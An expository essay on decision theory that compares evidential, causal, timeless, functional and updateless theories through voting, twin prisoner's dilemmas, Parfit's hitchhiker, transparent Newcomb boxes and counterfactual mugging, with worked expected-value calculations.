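In the exchange with Open Philanthropy, Nick Beckstead asked how he could estimate, even in principle, how many extra votes his decision gives his preferred candidate, beyond the standard answer of one. Demski's answer was to ask how strongly his decision correlates with other people's, and then how much that correlation changes if he forgets "some" of the relevant information. Demski said the correlation usually goes up a lot.

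The commenter quoted above set up a small example, without solving it, that makes Demski's answer easier to follow. There are ten voters and two candidates. Either every voter has a 60% chance of supporting the first candidate or every voter has a 40% chance, and at the start both possibilities are equally likely. If the agent treats her own vote as evidence, the number of votes she moves to the first candidate is:

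1 + Σ [P(voter i supports the first | I do) − P(voter i supports the first | I don't)]

The sum is over the other nine. If she votes for the first candidate, the probability of the favourable electorate rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and each of the others supports him with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If she votes for his opponent, the figure is 0.48. Nine differences of 0.04 add up to 0.36, so she moves 1.36 votes. A poll that tells her which electorate she is in makes the number smaller:

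| Probability of the favourable electorate before she votes | Votes moved |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.36 |
| 90% | 1.13 |
| 100% | 1.00 |

The answer therefore depends on what she forgets. A real voter has seen the turnout at earlier elections and heard from friends who have already voted, so she learns very little more from her own vote. If she sets the poll aside, she moves back up the table. Demski gives no rule for how much to set aside, so in this example any answer between 1 and 1.36 remains possible.

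Demski calls his answer "the EDT answer", and it differs from what a TDT agent would calculate. The ten voters share only the leaning of the electorate, which has the same place in the graph as the gum gene. A TDT agent who sets her own output leaves that leaning unchanged and changes exactly one vote. To change more, she would need reason to think that some of the other voters are running her computation, and she can't get that from voting figures alone.

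Demski also doubts that any of this should affect how people vote. If such arguments change an agent's mind, she belongs to a very small class of voters who reason that way, and should mostly act as if she controlled only her own vote. He adds that this might underestimate the effect. The Arbital page on voting raises the same worry but also suggests that she may belong to a larger group. Many people already vote because they think that people like them should, and studying these theories may only remove her reason for not joining them.

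### Twins who are not identical

The problem is sharper in the prisoner's dilemma, where everything depends on one other player. In the equation of Yudkowsky and Soares, the agent intervenes on a variable called FDT(P, G, x). P stands for her probabilities, G for her graph and x for what she has observed. The notation F(x) used earlier left out the first two. If her twin remembers something that she has forgotten, or sits in a room of a different colour, at least one of the three inputs differs. Strictly, the graph then contains two variables where the exact copies had one:

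FDT(P₁, G₁, x₁) → Agent's act

FDT(P₂, G₂, x₂) → Twin's act

When an agent sets the output of her own decision procedure, the output of a near copy changes only if her graph connects the two, and the theory's equation doesn't specify whether to connect them.

The 2022 post *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* reaches a similar conclusion by another route. Real agents cannot carry out FDT or UDT exactly, so they use shortcuts such as rules of thumb and estimates from random samples. Two agents will almost certainly use different shortcuts. The post therefore gives each of them her own node, and puts the ideal theory above both:

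Agent's approximation ← Ideal theory → Twin's approximation

An agent who intervenes on her own approximation cuts the arrow into it, so her twin's output doesn't change and she defects for the same reason a CDT agent does. The post contrasts this with a version of the theory in which she conditions on her output instead. In that version, her cooperation is evidence that the ideal theory recommends cooperating, and therefore that her twin will cooperate too.

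To put numbers on this, suppose she thinks it equally likely that the ideal theory recommends cooperating or defecting, and that each approximation matches it 90% of the time. The twins then act alike with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. With the payoffs from the exact-copy case, her options are worth:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| She conditions on her output | 1.64 | 1.36 |
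| She intervenes on her output | 1 | 2 |

Conditioning doesn't guarantee cooperation. If each approximation is only 80% accurate, the two figures in the first row swap and she defects. She also defects if she already knows what the ideal theory recommends, because her own output then gives her no further evidence about her twin.

The twins might be using exactly the same approximation. According to the post, this is too unlikely to help, since there are probably infinitely many approximations. But how likely it has to be depends on the payoffs. With the payoffs above, an agent who intervenes will cooperate only if the probability of a shared approximation exceeds one half. With Yudkowsky and Soares's payoffs, where mutual cooperation is worth $1,000,000 to each player and defecting adds $1,000, a probability above one in a thousand is enough. Small differences between twins are therefore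 most likely to prevent cooperation when the gain from defecting is large compared with the gain from cooperating.

Newcomb's predictor is less of a problem than a twin, who works out her own answer. If the predictor is trying to predict this particular agent, including its shortcuts, her forecast depends on the agent's approximation, and the post accepts that there is a good case for one-boxing.

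LessWrong's page on causal decision theory (CDT) gives an example with near copies that already exist. Two instances of the language model Opus 4.6 play a single prisoner's dilemma, and each has learned that most instances write out similar reasoning and then make the same choice. The page criticises CDT for apparently advising each instance to ignore this and defect. The instances share one trained network but may write out different reasoning, so they are more like the realistic twins than the exact copies.

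Soares thinks that players can cooperate without having identical minds. They need to share only the part that makes the decision, and they can keep that part small by reducing the problem to a simple abstract game. Two people who would never draw the same picture may still do the same short calculation about whether to hunt a stag together or a hare alone, and that calculation then determines what both of them do.

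The post discusses a similar case, in which both players follow the ideal theory exactly for simple problems and approximate it for the rest. It objects that they would have to draw the line between simple and difficult problems in exactly the same place. This seems too strict. The post's nodes stand for whole tables of situations and actions, whereas Yudkowsky's node stands for one computation with its inputs filled in, so the players need to agree only on the game they are playing. A commenter also objects that the post takes the rules for such nodes too seriously, since people add them to a model for practical purposes. Soares's account is plausible for a game that both players would simplify in the same way. It is less helpful when a player's memories or loyalties affect how she simplifies the game, because the other player doesn't share them.

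Arbital acknowledges that TDT's graphs may be unable to represent anything more complicated than "run this exact algorithm in two different places". It also describes a method that can handle different algorithms if each player can read the other's source code. A program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Another, PrudentBot, cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but defects against a program that always cooperates. FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate with each other despite having different code, because their cooperation depends on proofs about each other and not on a shared node in a graph. The method doesn't cover voters or human twins, who can't read each other's code, and Arbital warns that it gives strange results in some cases even for programs.

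## Parfit's hitchhiker: intervening on something already observed

In Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, the agent has already seen something that depends on her decision by the time she makes it, unlike in the problems so far. She is dying in the desert when a driver stops and offers her a lift into town, provided that she then withdraws $1,000 from a cash machine and hands it over. The driver can't enforce the deal once they arrive, but can tell with 99% accuracy whether somebody is lying, and drives off if the promise seems false. Yudkowsky and Soares put the cost of dying at $1,000,000. The agent cares only about her own money and survival, so neither gratitude nor the promise itself gives her a reason to pay. She is now in town and has to decide whether to pay the driver.

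A CDT agent refuses, because paying costs her $1,000 and gets her nothing. An EDT agent also refuses, because she already knows that she is in town, so refusing would not be evidence that she is still in the desert. According to Arbital, she would conclude that the driver had misread her face. While still in the desert, both agents can foresee that they will refuse, so neither can sincerely promise to pay, and the driver will nearly always leave them there.

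The figures are very different if we calculate them from the prior, before anybody knows whether the driver will take her:

Pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

Refuse: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

Causal theorists accept these figures, and a CDT agent in the desert would commit herself to paying if she could. But causal theorists deny that the figures still matter once she has reached town.

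### The same problem with transparent boxes

Gary Drescher published a version of Newcomb's problem in 2006 in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor simulates the agent seeing $1,000 in box A and $1,000,000 in box B, and puts the million in the real box B only if the simulated agent takes box B alone. She doesn't try to predict what the agent would do on seeing box B empty. Some agents would take both boxes if box B were full and only box B if it were empty. If her prediction had to match the agent's choice in both cases, she would be wrong about such an agent whether or not she filled the box.

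The two problems match outcome for outcome, provided that an agent who finds box B empty takes the $1,000 in box A.

| Hitchhiker | Value | Transparent boxes | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| In town, pays | −$1,000 | Box B full, takes only box B | $1,000,000 |
| In town, refuses | $0 | Box B full, takes both | $1,001,000 |
| Still in the desert | −$1,000,000 | Box B empty, takes box A's $1,000 | $1,000 |

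Each amount on the right is $1,001,000 more than the one on the left. Adding a constant to every outcome can't change which option is best, so an expected-utility theory that recommends paying the driver should also recommend taking one box.

Yudkowsky and Soares observe that some philosophers want to pay the driver but take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They suggest that presentation causes the difference. Death in the desert is vivid in one story and the abandoned $1,000 is vivid in the other, and refusing to pay also looks like betraying someone who saved your life. The appearance of betrayal is a good reason to distrust the intuition about the driver, since the problem rules out any concern for her. But this doesn't settle which intuition to give up, and someone who is sure about taking both boxes can conclude that a purely selfish hitchhiker should refuse to pay.

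### Keeping the arrival fixed or recomputing it

Let F(town) be what the agent's decision function returns when she observes that she is in town. The driver's forecast depends on it, and so does the payment:

F(town) → Forecast → Arrival → Payoff

F(town) → Payment → Payoff

The agent has seen that Arrival has the value "town", but Arrival is also downstream of F(town), the variable she is about to set. When she varies F(town), she can hold Arrival at the value she has seen or let it change along with everything else downstream.

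Pearl's method for counterfactuals lets it change. Arbital gives an informal version, using the question of what would have happened if Lee Harvey Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy. We imagine the same past up to Oswald's decision, change only the decision, and run events forward again. When somebody has observed how things turned out, the full order is:

1. Infer the background facts, meaning the values of variables that have no arrows into them in the graph, from what she has observed.
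2. Cut the arrows into the variable she is asking about and set it to the supposed value.
3. Recompute everything downstream, including anything she has observed.

A woman who slipped on a wet pavement this morning might ask whether she would have slipped if somebody had dried it first. Her fall is evidence that her shoes have a poor grip, so she takes that into account when she imagines the pavement dry. She doesn't assume that she falls in the imagined case, although she is certain she fell in the real one, because then the answer could only be yes.

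Suppose the lie detector is perfect. If the hitchhiker sets F(town) to "pay", the driver forecasts payment and takes her to town, and she loses $1,000. If she sets it to "refuse", the driver forecasts refusal and leaves her, and she loses $1,000,000. So she pays. When F(town) is "refuse", she can't hold her arrival fixed by conditioning on it, because it has probability zero. She would also have to cut the arrow into Arrival and treat it as unrelated to the forecast. Refusing would then be better by $1,000.

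If the driver is right 99% of the time, an agent can set F(town) to "refuse" and still hold fixed, without contradiction, that she is in town. She then infers that the driver misread her. Since refusing costs her nothing and paying costs $1,000, she refuses.

Pearl's order gives a less tidy result when the driver is 99% accurate, because the graph now needs a background variable for whether the driver reads the agent correctly. In the first step, the agent uses her arrival to revise the probability that the driver read her correctly, and the size of the revision depends on how likely she thought she was to pay.

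| Her earlier probability of paying | Probability that the driver read her correctly, given her arrival | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | −$1,000,000 | $0 |
| 1% | 50% | −$500,500 | −$500,000 |
| 50% | 99% | −$10,990 | −$990,000 |
| 100% | 100% | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 |

Someone who was certain that she would refuse to pay must conclude from her arrival that the driver misread her. She reasons that such a driver would have left an honest passenger behind, so she refuses, as she expected. Someone who was certain that she would pay takes her arrival as proof that the driver read her correctly, and she pays. The agent switches from refusing to paying when her prior probability of paying is just above 1%. The exact figures assume that a single background fact decides whether the driver misreads honest people and liars alike. If these are separate facts, paying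 looks less disastrous in the top row, but the agent there still refuses.

So recomputing the arrival is not quite enough to guarantee that she pays. She also has to either ignore the arrival as evidence about the driver's accuracy or expect in advance that she might well pay.

### Two definitions of the logical do-operator

The 2026 post *Operationalizing FDT* treats this as a gap in FDT's definition. An intervention on a physical act can be defined in two ways. In the first, the agent cuts the arrows into the act and conditions on the act having a certain value. In the second, she also forgets the values of everything downstream of the act before she conditions. The two are equivalent for a CDT agent, because everything downstream of her act is still in the future and she has observed none of it.

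This is no longer true when she intervenes on the output of an algorithm. The driver consulted that output, in effect, before the agent's body had done anything, so one of its consequences can already be in front of her. The post separates forgetting from cutting, which gives four options:

| | Keep what she has observed downstream | Forget it |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the arrows into the output | Option 1: refuses | Option 2: pays |
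| Leave them in place | Option 3: refuses | Option 4: pays |

Option 3 is ordinary EDT. In this problem, whether the agent pays depends only on whether she forgets that she is in town. In the post's example, rescue is worth 1,000 and the fare costs 1, so an agent who has forgotten compares 999 for paying with 0 for refusing. Options 2 and 4 differ in other problems, such as a variant of the termite letter, and the post leaves the choice between them open.

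Forgetting the arrival is more drastic than following Pearl's order, in which the agent first uses her arrival to learn about the driver and then lets it change. If she forgets it, she learns nothing from it, so her figures at 99% are the original −$10,990 and −$990,000, whatever she expected of herself. This removes the awkward top row of the earlier table, but it also discards evidence she has.

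It is also unclear how anyone could forget in the right way. The agent must forget the value of a fact but remember how it depends on other facts. The post suggests that she might return to her beliefs from before she worked out the value. Alternatively, she might measure how much structure the arguments for two facts share, which would let her draw the graph without pretending to be ignorant. According to the post, a reader may instead reject the whole calculation and hold that the hitchhiker should pay only if she has committed herself to paying.

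### How the observation enters FDT's formula

Yudkowsky and Soares's equation for FDT already contains an answer, which is easiest to see if we put it next to the one for CDT:

CDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | x, do(a)) × U(o)

FDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(F(x) = a)) × U(o)

In the first formula, x is evidence, so when the CDT agent reaches town, she also conditions on being there. In the second, x appears only in the name of the variable, so when the FDT agent reaches town, she intervenes on F(town) instead of F(desert) but leaves her probabilities unchanged. Her expected values are then −$10,990 for paying and −$990,000 for refusing, as in option 2.

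Yudkowsky and Soares work through the transparent boxes in the same way. Their graph has one variable for the output on seeing a full box, F(full), and another for the output on seeing an empty one, F(empty). The prediction determines which box the agent sees, and therefore which of the two variables controls her body. Suppose she sees a full box and thinks that she would have taken both boxes from an empty display with probability q. Her options are worth:

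One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q

Taking one box is better for every q from 0 to 1, so she leaves the $1,000 even though she can see the million. When she supposes that F(full) is "both", she imagines that the box would probably be empty. The decision function she is running now would still have determined the prediction, but her body would probably never have carried out its answer for a full box.

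The paper's formula for this example includes "OBS = full", the observation of a full box, next to the intervention. This must be a slip, because neither the paper's general equation nor its calculation includes the observation. If the calculation did include it, the agent would compare $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 and take both boxes.

This form of FDT sets one output at a time. That is enough here because the driver responds only to F(town) and the predictor only to F(full). The problem of the two rooms will require choosing between whole policies. The formula also leaves out every observation, even those the choice could not have affected, which becomes important in counterfactual mugging.

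### Whether an agent in town should use the prior

Yudkowsky and Soares offer several arguments for paying and for taking one transparent box. One is that an FDT agent gets the benefit of committing in advance without any contract or ritual. Causal theorists can give the same reply as in Newcomb's problem, and Joyce, for one, accepts that a rational agent's later choices can differ from her plans.

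Another argument starts from a principle economists usually hold, that a rational agent should never expect free information to make her worse off. An EDT agent facing transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold. If she can see inside the boxes, she takes both, so before looking she expects $11,000. If the predictor knows that she will be blindfolded, she faces the ordinary Newcomb problem, in which she takes one box and expects $990,000. The blindfold is therefore worth up to $979,000 to her. This result counts against EDT but not against CDT, whose followers take both boxes with or without a blindfold.

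As in Newcomb's problem, Yudkowsky and Soares argue mainly from how well each kind of agent does. Almost all FDT agents reach town, and almost all CDT and EDT agents die. Schwarz objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that someone who already faces a blackmailer can't choose not to face one, so it is irrelevant that a different sort of person would have avoided the threat. The same reasoning applies to the hitchhiker, who is already in town when deciding whether to pay and so isn't choosing between town and desert.

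An FDT agent can agree that her payment doesn't cause her rescue. She asks what would follow if the function that the driver consulted had returned "don't pay", and in that case she would have died. The objection is that this is the wrong question once she knows the driver's decision. Both sides can accept every arrow in the graph. They disagree about whether a choice should be the best one given everything the agent knows, or the best output for her decision function to have in that situation. The second standard is attractive in this case because nearly everyone who follows it lives, but once she is at the cash machine, the first saves her $1,000 at no risk.

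### Two readings of TDT

It is hard to say whether a TDT agent pays. The TDT formula given earlier for the exact copy conditions on the "rest of universe", so the answer depends on whether the agent's arrival in town belongs to the rest of the universe or to the consequences of her computation.

Arbital treats the driver's prediction as a consequence of what the agent decides in the city. Its graph has separate outputs for the desert and the city, with an arrow from the city output to the prediction. Arbital notes that problems of this kind are generally easier to handle by choosing a whole policy, but that setting the city output is enough here. The agent changes no earlier cause, runs the model forward, and finds that she would have died in the desert if she hadn't chosen to pay, so on this reading TDT pays.

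The other reading starts from a formula that Daniel Hintze published in 2014. In the notation used here, with s for the agent's sense data, it is:

TDT: EU(a) = Σ P(TDT(s) = a ↪ o | s) × U(o)

The agent conditions on her observations, s, which include her arrival once she is in town. If that condition still applies after the intervention, she compares −$1,000 for paying with $0 for not paying and refuses to pay, as a CDT agent would. A TDT agent would then one-box in Newcomb's problem only when the box is opaque.

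But the formula doesn't require this. It uses the probability, given s, that o would follow if her computation returned a. She can work this out in Pearl's order, first using s to infer the background facts and then recomputing whether she arrives. The CDT formula above differs because it includes the observation alongside the intervention, so the observation describes the world in which the act has already changed. An agent who follows Pearl's order can therefore condition on what she sees and still pay, at least if the lie detector is perfect.

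The 2010 paper fits Arbital's reading better, because Yudkowsky presents TDT as an extension of causal networks and his agent recomputes what lies downstream of her computation. However, the paper's abstract names three problems, and none of them tests that reading, because the agent never sees a result of her decision before she makes it. The three are Newcomb's problem, the one-shot prisoner's dilemma and Solomon's problem, which has the same structure as the gum example.

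Yudkowsky addressed the question directly in the comments on Drescher's 2010 post *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*. He wrote that an agent may already have observed facts that depend on a decision she is still making, and that such facts should change "in the Pearl, directional way" when she supposes a different decision. This is strong evidence of what he intended, although he also called this part of the theory unfinished.

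If TDT recomputes the arrival, it agrees with FDT when the driver is a perfect predictor. If the driver is only 99% accurate, a TDT agent who first infers the background facts can still conclude that she should refuse to pay if she was almost certain that she would refuse, while an FDT agent can't. The two theories also differ over observations that are not downstream of the choice, because recomputing leaves those fixed.

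### Choosing a digit of pi

Drescher's post shows what can go wrong when an agent keeps an observation and reasons backwards from it. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* had said that an agent should treat her choice as determining her own computation and every computation that depends on it. When Drescher asked what "depends" meant, Yudkowsky answered that one computation depends on another if supposing different outputs for the second lets us infer new facts about the output of the first.

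Drescher then changed the transparent-box problem. An infallible simulation still determines whether the agent would take one box on seeing the million. A second module calculates whether a certain digit of pi is zero. The digit is so far along that the agent can only assign a 10% probability to its being zero. The predictor fills box B if either the simulated agent takes one box or the digit is zero, but not both.

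The agent sees a full box. She knows how the predictor filled it, so she can reason as follows:

| She supposes that she takes | The simulated agent takes | For the box to be full, the digit must be |
|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | Not zero |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | Zero |

From any output she supposes for her own computation, she can infer a fact about the digit. By Yudkowsky's definition, the digit therefore depends on her decision, and she should vary the two together. If she strongly prefers the digit to be zero, she takes both boxes to make it zero. But arithmetic determines the digit, and nobody in the story can influence it.

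Suppose she receives a bonus of $1 billion if the digit is zero. By her mistaken reasoning, taking one box gives her $1,000,000, and taking both gives her $1,001,000 plus the bonus. She would take both even without the bonus, because she believes that changing the digit along with the simulation keeps the box full.

Now imagine many agents, each with a different digit. The digit is zero for about 10% of those who take one box from a full display and for about 10% of those who take both. But the first kind of agent finds the million 90% of the time and the second kind only 10% of the time. If all of them take the $1,000 when box B is empty, the averages are:

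One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $900,100

Both boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

The bonus adds an average of $100 million to each and makes no difference to the comparison.

Yudkowsky accepted that the example exposed a gap. He considered building a full account of which mathematical facts make others true, but preferred to separate what the agent learns by reasoning from what she learns by looking. She knows how her decision and the digit are related only because she has seen the box. The box should therefore be a physical node with arrows into it from both:

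Her computation → Simulation → Box B ← Digit of pi

If she now supposes a different decision, the change carries forward only to the box, which would probably have been empty, and the digit stays the same. The same repair makes her pay the driver. In both cases she lets an observed fact change instead of holding it fixed and adjusting something else to fit.

Yudkowsky's rule is to draw this kind of boundary wherever the agent's computation has already affected something physical. He admitted that the rule looked ad hoc, but found it also handled another case. A reliable informant tells the agent that she will make the same choice in a prisoner's dilemma as Agent X, which turns out to be a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it. The informant knows this only because he checked both answers. Cooperating would not change the paper, so Yudkowsky thinks the agent should defect. The case would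 be different if she had compared two programs and proved that they return the same answer before she knew the answer.

Drescher doubted that anyone could separate reasoning from observation so neatly. An agent who reads a theorem off an automatic prover's screen has learned it by looking at a physical object, yet surely she should be able to use it as mathematics. Conversely, the predictor could tell an agent whose eyes are shut that the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe imply that the box contains a million. She would then have learned about the box as a mathematical result.

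An FDT agent avoids the original mistake because she never conditions on the full box, so she has no premise from which to infer the digit. If her graph also has no arrow from F(full) to the digit, she gets the averages above and takes one box. But she still has to decide which facts count as observations. *Operationalizing FDT* proposes that she never update on what she observes but do update, to some extent, on logical arguments. She must then treat a sum she does in her head differently from the same sum done on a calculator, and the post calls this boundary "arbitrary and ugly".

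## Counterfactual mugging: acting for situations known not to be actual

The hitchhiker's arrival in town depended on what she would decide there, but in counterfactual mugging, from Vladimir Nesov's 2009 post *Counterfactual Mugging*, the agent has learned something that her decision could not have affected. A predictor called Omega, which she knows to be honest and reliable, tells her that a fair coin it just tossed landed tails, and asks her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would pay on tails.

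She had not heard of the deal before the toss, so she could not commit herself in advance, and she will never meet Omega again. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, a coin toss might split the world into branches, and her $100 could then enrich a real person in another branch. Nesov therefore stipulates that this coin lands tails in nearly all branches.

Before the toss, her options are worth:

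Pay: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

Refuse: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $0 = $0

Once she updates on tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. The two calculations can conflict even if Omega is imperfect. If its forecasts are right 99% of the time, paying is worth $4,900 from the prior and refusing is worth $50. Paying is worth more from the prior as long as the accuracy is above 50.5%.

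A commenter on Nesov's post offers a more ordinary version. Two lottery tickets are left at $100 each, and one of them will win $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you. It loses, and he asks for his $100. Another commenter thinks you still owe him, but others point out that Bob is a friend who may do you more favours. It is also unclear whether he would have kept the winnings from someone who wouldn't have covered the loss. The story is easier to accept than Nesov's because it includes reasons for paying that Nesov removed.

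### Why a TDT agent keeps her money

Let F(tails) be what the agent's decision function returns when Omega says "tails" and asks for the money. The forecast and the payment both depend on it:

F(tails) → Forecast → Prize ← Coin

F(tails) → Payment

A TDT agent who follows Pearl's order first infers from Omega's report that the coin landed tails. She then sets F(tails) and recomputes everything downstream of it. Setting it to "pay" changes Omega's forecast to "she pays", but the coin is still tails because no arrow runs from F(tails) to the coin. Omega awards the prize only on heads, so she would lose $100 and get nothing, and she refuses.

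TDT agents refuse to pay even on the generous reading of TDT, on which the hitchhiker pays a driver who is a perfect predictor. She pays on that reading because her arrival depends on her decision, whereas the result of the coin toss doesn't depend on the agent's decision. CDT and EDT agents also refuse.

In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky expected TDT to solve 95% of the Newcomb-like problems he had seen in the literature, including the hitchhiker. He acknowledged that some problems remained open and that Nesov and Dai might have solved one of them with an updateless theory. According to the introduction to the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, FDT and UDT superseded TDT because a TDT agent refuses to pay in cases like counterfactual mugging.

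LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* instead calls TDT's answer "undefined", and reports Yudkowsky's view that an agent should pay if she will face the problem repeatedly. Paying today then improves her chance of $10,000 next time, and the wiki notes that CDT seems to recommend it too. "Undefined" seems too cautious for Nesov's single encounter, because a TDT agent who conditions on what she has seen gets a definite answer from the graph.

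### UDT1 as a procedure

Dai's agent starts from a different model of the world. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, he treats a universe as a program that calls the agent's decision algorithm, S, as a subroutine. The agent doesn't know which program describes her universe, so she has a list of candidates P₁, P₂, and so on. A history Eᵢ is a complete record of how program Pᵢ runs. On receiving an input X, she proceeds as follows:

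1. Take the list of programs, and the utility function over their histories, exactly as they were before X arrived.
2. Pick a possible output Y and suppose that S returns Y on input X.
3. Trace the consequences in every program, wherever it calls S on X or contains something logically related to that output.
4. Form a probability distribution, P_Y, over the resulting histories.
5. Average the utility of the histories by that distribution.
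6. Do the same for every other possible output and return the best one.

Dai's formula for the fifth step is:

UDT1: EU(Y) = Σ P_Y(E₁, E₂, …) × U(E₁, E₂, …)

The sum runs over combinations of histories, one for each program. If the agent's preferences about what happens in one program don't depend on what happens in the others, the formula simplifies to a sum of the utilities of the programs' histories, with a fixed weight for each program.

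"Logically related" covers more than exact copies. A program might contain a different subroutine that always returns the same output as S, one that agrees with S only on some inputs, or a predictor. The probabilities in the fourth step come from the "mathematical intuition" that Dai leaves as a placeholder.

Dai runs the procedure on counterfactual mugging, with an agent who starts with $100. (In his version, Omega asks for money on heads; the figures here follow Nesov.) The coin lands tails in one program and heads in the other, each with weight one half. In the tails program, Omega calls S on the input "tails" and takes $100 if S returns "pay". In the heads program, Omega predicts what S would return on "tails" and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "pay".

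| S returns, on input "tails" | Balance in the tails program | Balance in the heads program | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

Paying is better by $4,950. If Omega is fallible, the agent has to examine Omega's prediction function to judge how closely the forecast follows her output. She pays if choosing "pay" raises the probability of a favourable forecast by more than one percentage point. Dai assumes that utility equals money. Someone who has only $100 and dreads being penniless might follow the same procedure and refuse.

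### When ignoring the other worlds is safe

Dai uses an urn of five red and five white balls to answer the objection that an agent who never updates can't learn anything. Someone draws the balls one at a time without putting them back, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the next ball is red. Her predictions are scored with a logarithmic rule, so her average score is highest if she states the true proportion of red balls remaining.

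If the first ball was red, her input is the history "red". The orders that begin with white never call S on that input, so they add the same amount to every answer, and she can leave them out. The next ball is red in four ninths of the orders that begin with red, so her best answer is 4/9, the same as if she had updated.

A UDT1 agent can't leave out the heads program in Nesov's case, because Omega's forecast in that program depends on what S returns on "tails". Such an agent therefore behaves as though she had updated unless something in a world she has ruled out depends on what she would do in this one.

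The heads program is an epistemic counterfactual, a situation that was possible under the agent's prior but that her observation rules out. She knows the coin landed tails, and would say so if someone offered her money to name the side, with no predictor involved. But when she rates her options, the heads program keeps its weight of one half. As *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) describes it, her decision affects two universes of equal weight, and learning which one she is in makes no difference.

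A TDT agent takes account of other instances of herself, such as her copy in the prisoner's dilemma and the predictor's model of her in Newcomb's problem, but only those in the world she believes she is in. A UDT1 agent also takes account of instances in worlds she believes are not actual. In counterfactual mugging, she gives up $100 for the sake of one such instance.

### Whether FDT is updateless

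In the published formula for FDT, the observation only determines which output the agent sets. An FDT agent who has heard "tails" therefore sets F(tails) but still assigns heads a 50% probability. She calculates an expected gain of $4,950 from paying and $0 from refusing, so she pays.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend this treatment of observations when discussing blackmail, suggesting that an FDT agent should consider that she might have observed something different if her action were different. That is true of a blackmail letter and of the hitchhiker's arrival, but not of the coin, which would have landed tails whatever she was going to do. Their defence therefore doesn't cover every case that their formula covers. To justify paying Omega, they would have to rely on another of their arguments, that an agent should act as she would have committed herself to act if given the chance.

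Some of their colleagues disagree about whether the name "FDT" implies updatelessness. In the exchange with Open Philanthropy, Demski describes FDT as a framework that includes both updateful and updateless theories, and says that "Updateful FDT is basically TDT." Rob Bensinger, who took part for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and published the conversation, replies that the term was not meant to be so broad. As he understands the intention, an FDT agent identifies with her algorithm and is updateless, but the theory leaves open whether she should condition on her output or intervene on it. He adds that the paper was written for philosophers unfamiliar with these ideas and leaves out many such details.

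Scott Garrabrant, another researcher at the institute, separates three questions: whether the agent identifies with an algorithm or a physical object, whether she reasons like an evidentialist or a causal theorist, and whether she updates. He thinks the paper is mainly about identifying with an algorithm. Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy had been reading FDT as roughly an updateless version of CDT. In a message that Bensinger quotes, Soares says they didn't call FDT "UDT" partly because Dai doesn't endorse FDT's emphasis on causal graphs.

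Bensinger's account fits the printed equation better, because an agent who follows the equation pays Omega, unlike a TDT agent. But Demski's usage is helpful for describing an agent who identifies with her algorithm but updates before choosing. Whether it is true that "FDT pays" therefore depends on which usage the writer has in mind.

Carlsmith also asked for a case that separates an agent who chooses whole policies but still updates on what she observes from an updateless one. Demski answered with counterfactual mugging. If the agent conditions on tails and then compares policies, every policy that includes paying on tails still costs her $100 and brings her nothing.

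| | Conditions on tails | Uses the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses one output | Refuses | Pays |
| Chooses a whole policy | Refuses | Pays |

Only the column matters here. UDT1.1, which chooses a policy, therefore gives the same answer as UDT1.

### A digit of pi in place of the coin

A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* credits a researcher named Korff with inventing the case independently and then trying to extend it to algorithms. The usual extension replaces the coin with a mathematical fact, such as a distant digit of pi. If the digit is even, Omega asks for $100. If it is odd, Omega gives $10,000 to anyone it predicts would have paid had it been even.

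Before calculating anything, the agent gives each possibility a 50% probability, so a promise to pay is worth $4,950 to her, as it was with the coin. Omega then tells her that the digit is even.

The coin gave UDT1 two programs to weigh. Here there is a single program, with a line that calculates the digit, and in its only consistent history the digit is even. Any remaining chance that the digit is odd has to come from the agent's mathematical intuition. Let q be the probability it gives to an odd digit, and suppose that Omega predicts perfectly. Then:

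Pay: q × $10,000 − (1 − q) × $100

Refuse: $0

She pays if q is above about 1%. On this reading of Dai's procedure, Omega's announcement alone leaves q at one half, so she pays, because the announcement is part of her input and a UDT1 agent does not condition on its input. But if her mathematical intuition is good enough to calculate the digit, q falls to zero and she refuses.

If Omega can foresee that she will work out the digit and refuse to pay, she expects to get nothing. If she can't work it out, she expects $4,950. She would therefore give up nearly $5,000 to remain unable to work it out, much as an EDT agent facing transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold.

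To avoid this, she could rate her options by the mathematical beliefs she held before she did the calculation, an approach known as logical updatelessness. She must set aside enough mathematics that she no longer knows the digit, but keep enough to work out that Omega's forecast follows her output, since otherwise she has no reason to pay. In the later post *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai lists logical updatelessness among the unsolved problems and says it is unclear how to make the most obvious version work.

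Some people would pay for the coin but not for the digit, because the coin could have landed heads, while an even digit of pi could not have been odd. An idea in Dai's original post would support this distinction. He proposes that a general decision theory should by default allow for Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists physically. If the hypothesis is true, there is a world where the coin landed heads, and the agent's policy wins $10,000 for someone there. But no mathematical structure contains an odd version of an even digit, so paying for the digit benefits nobody.

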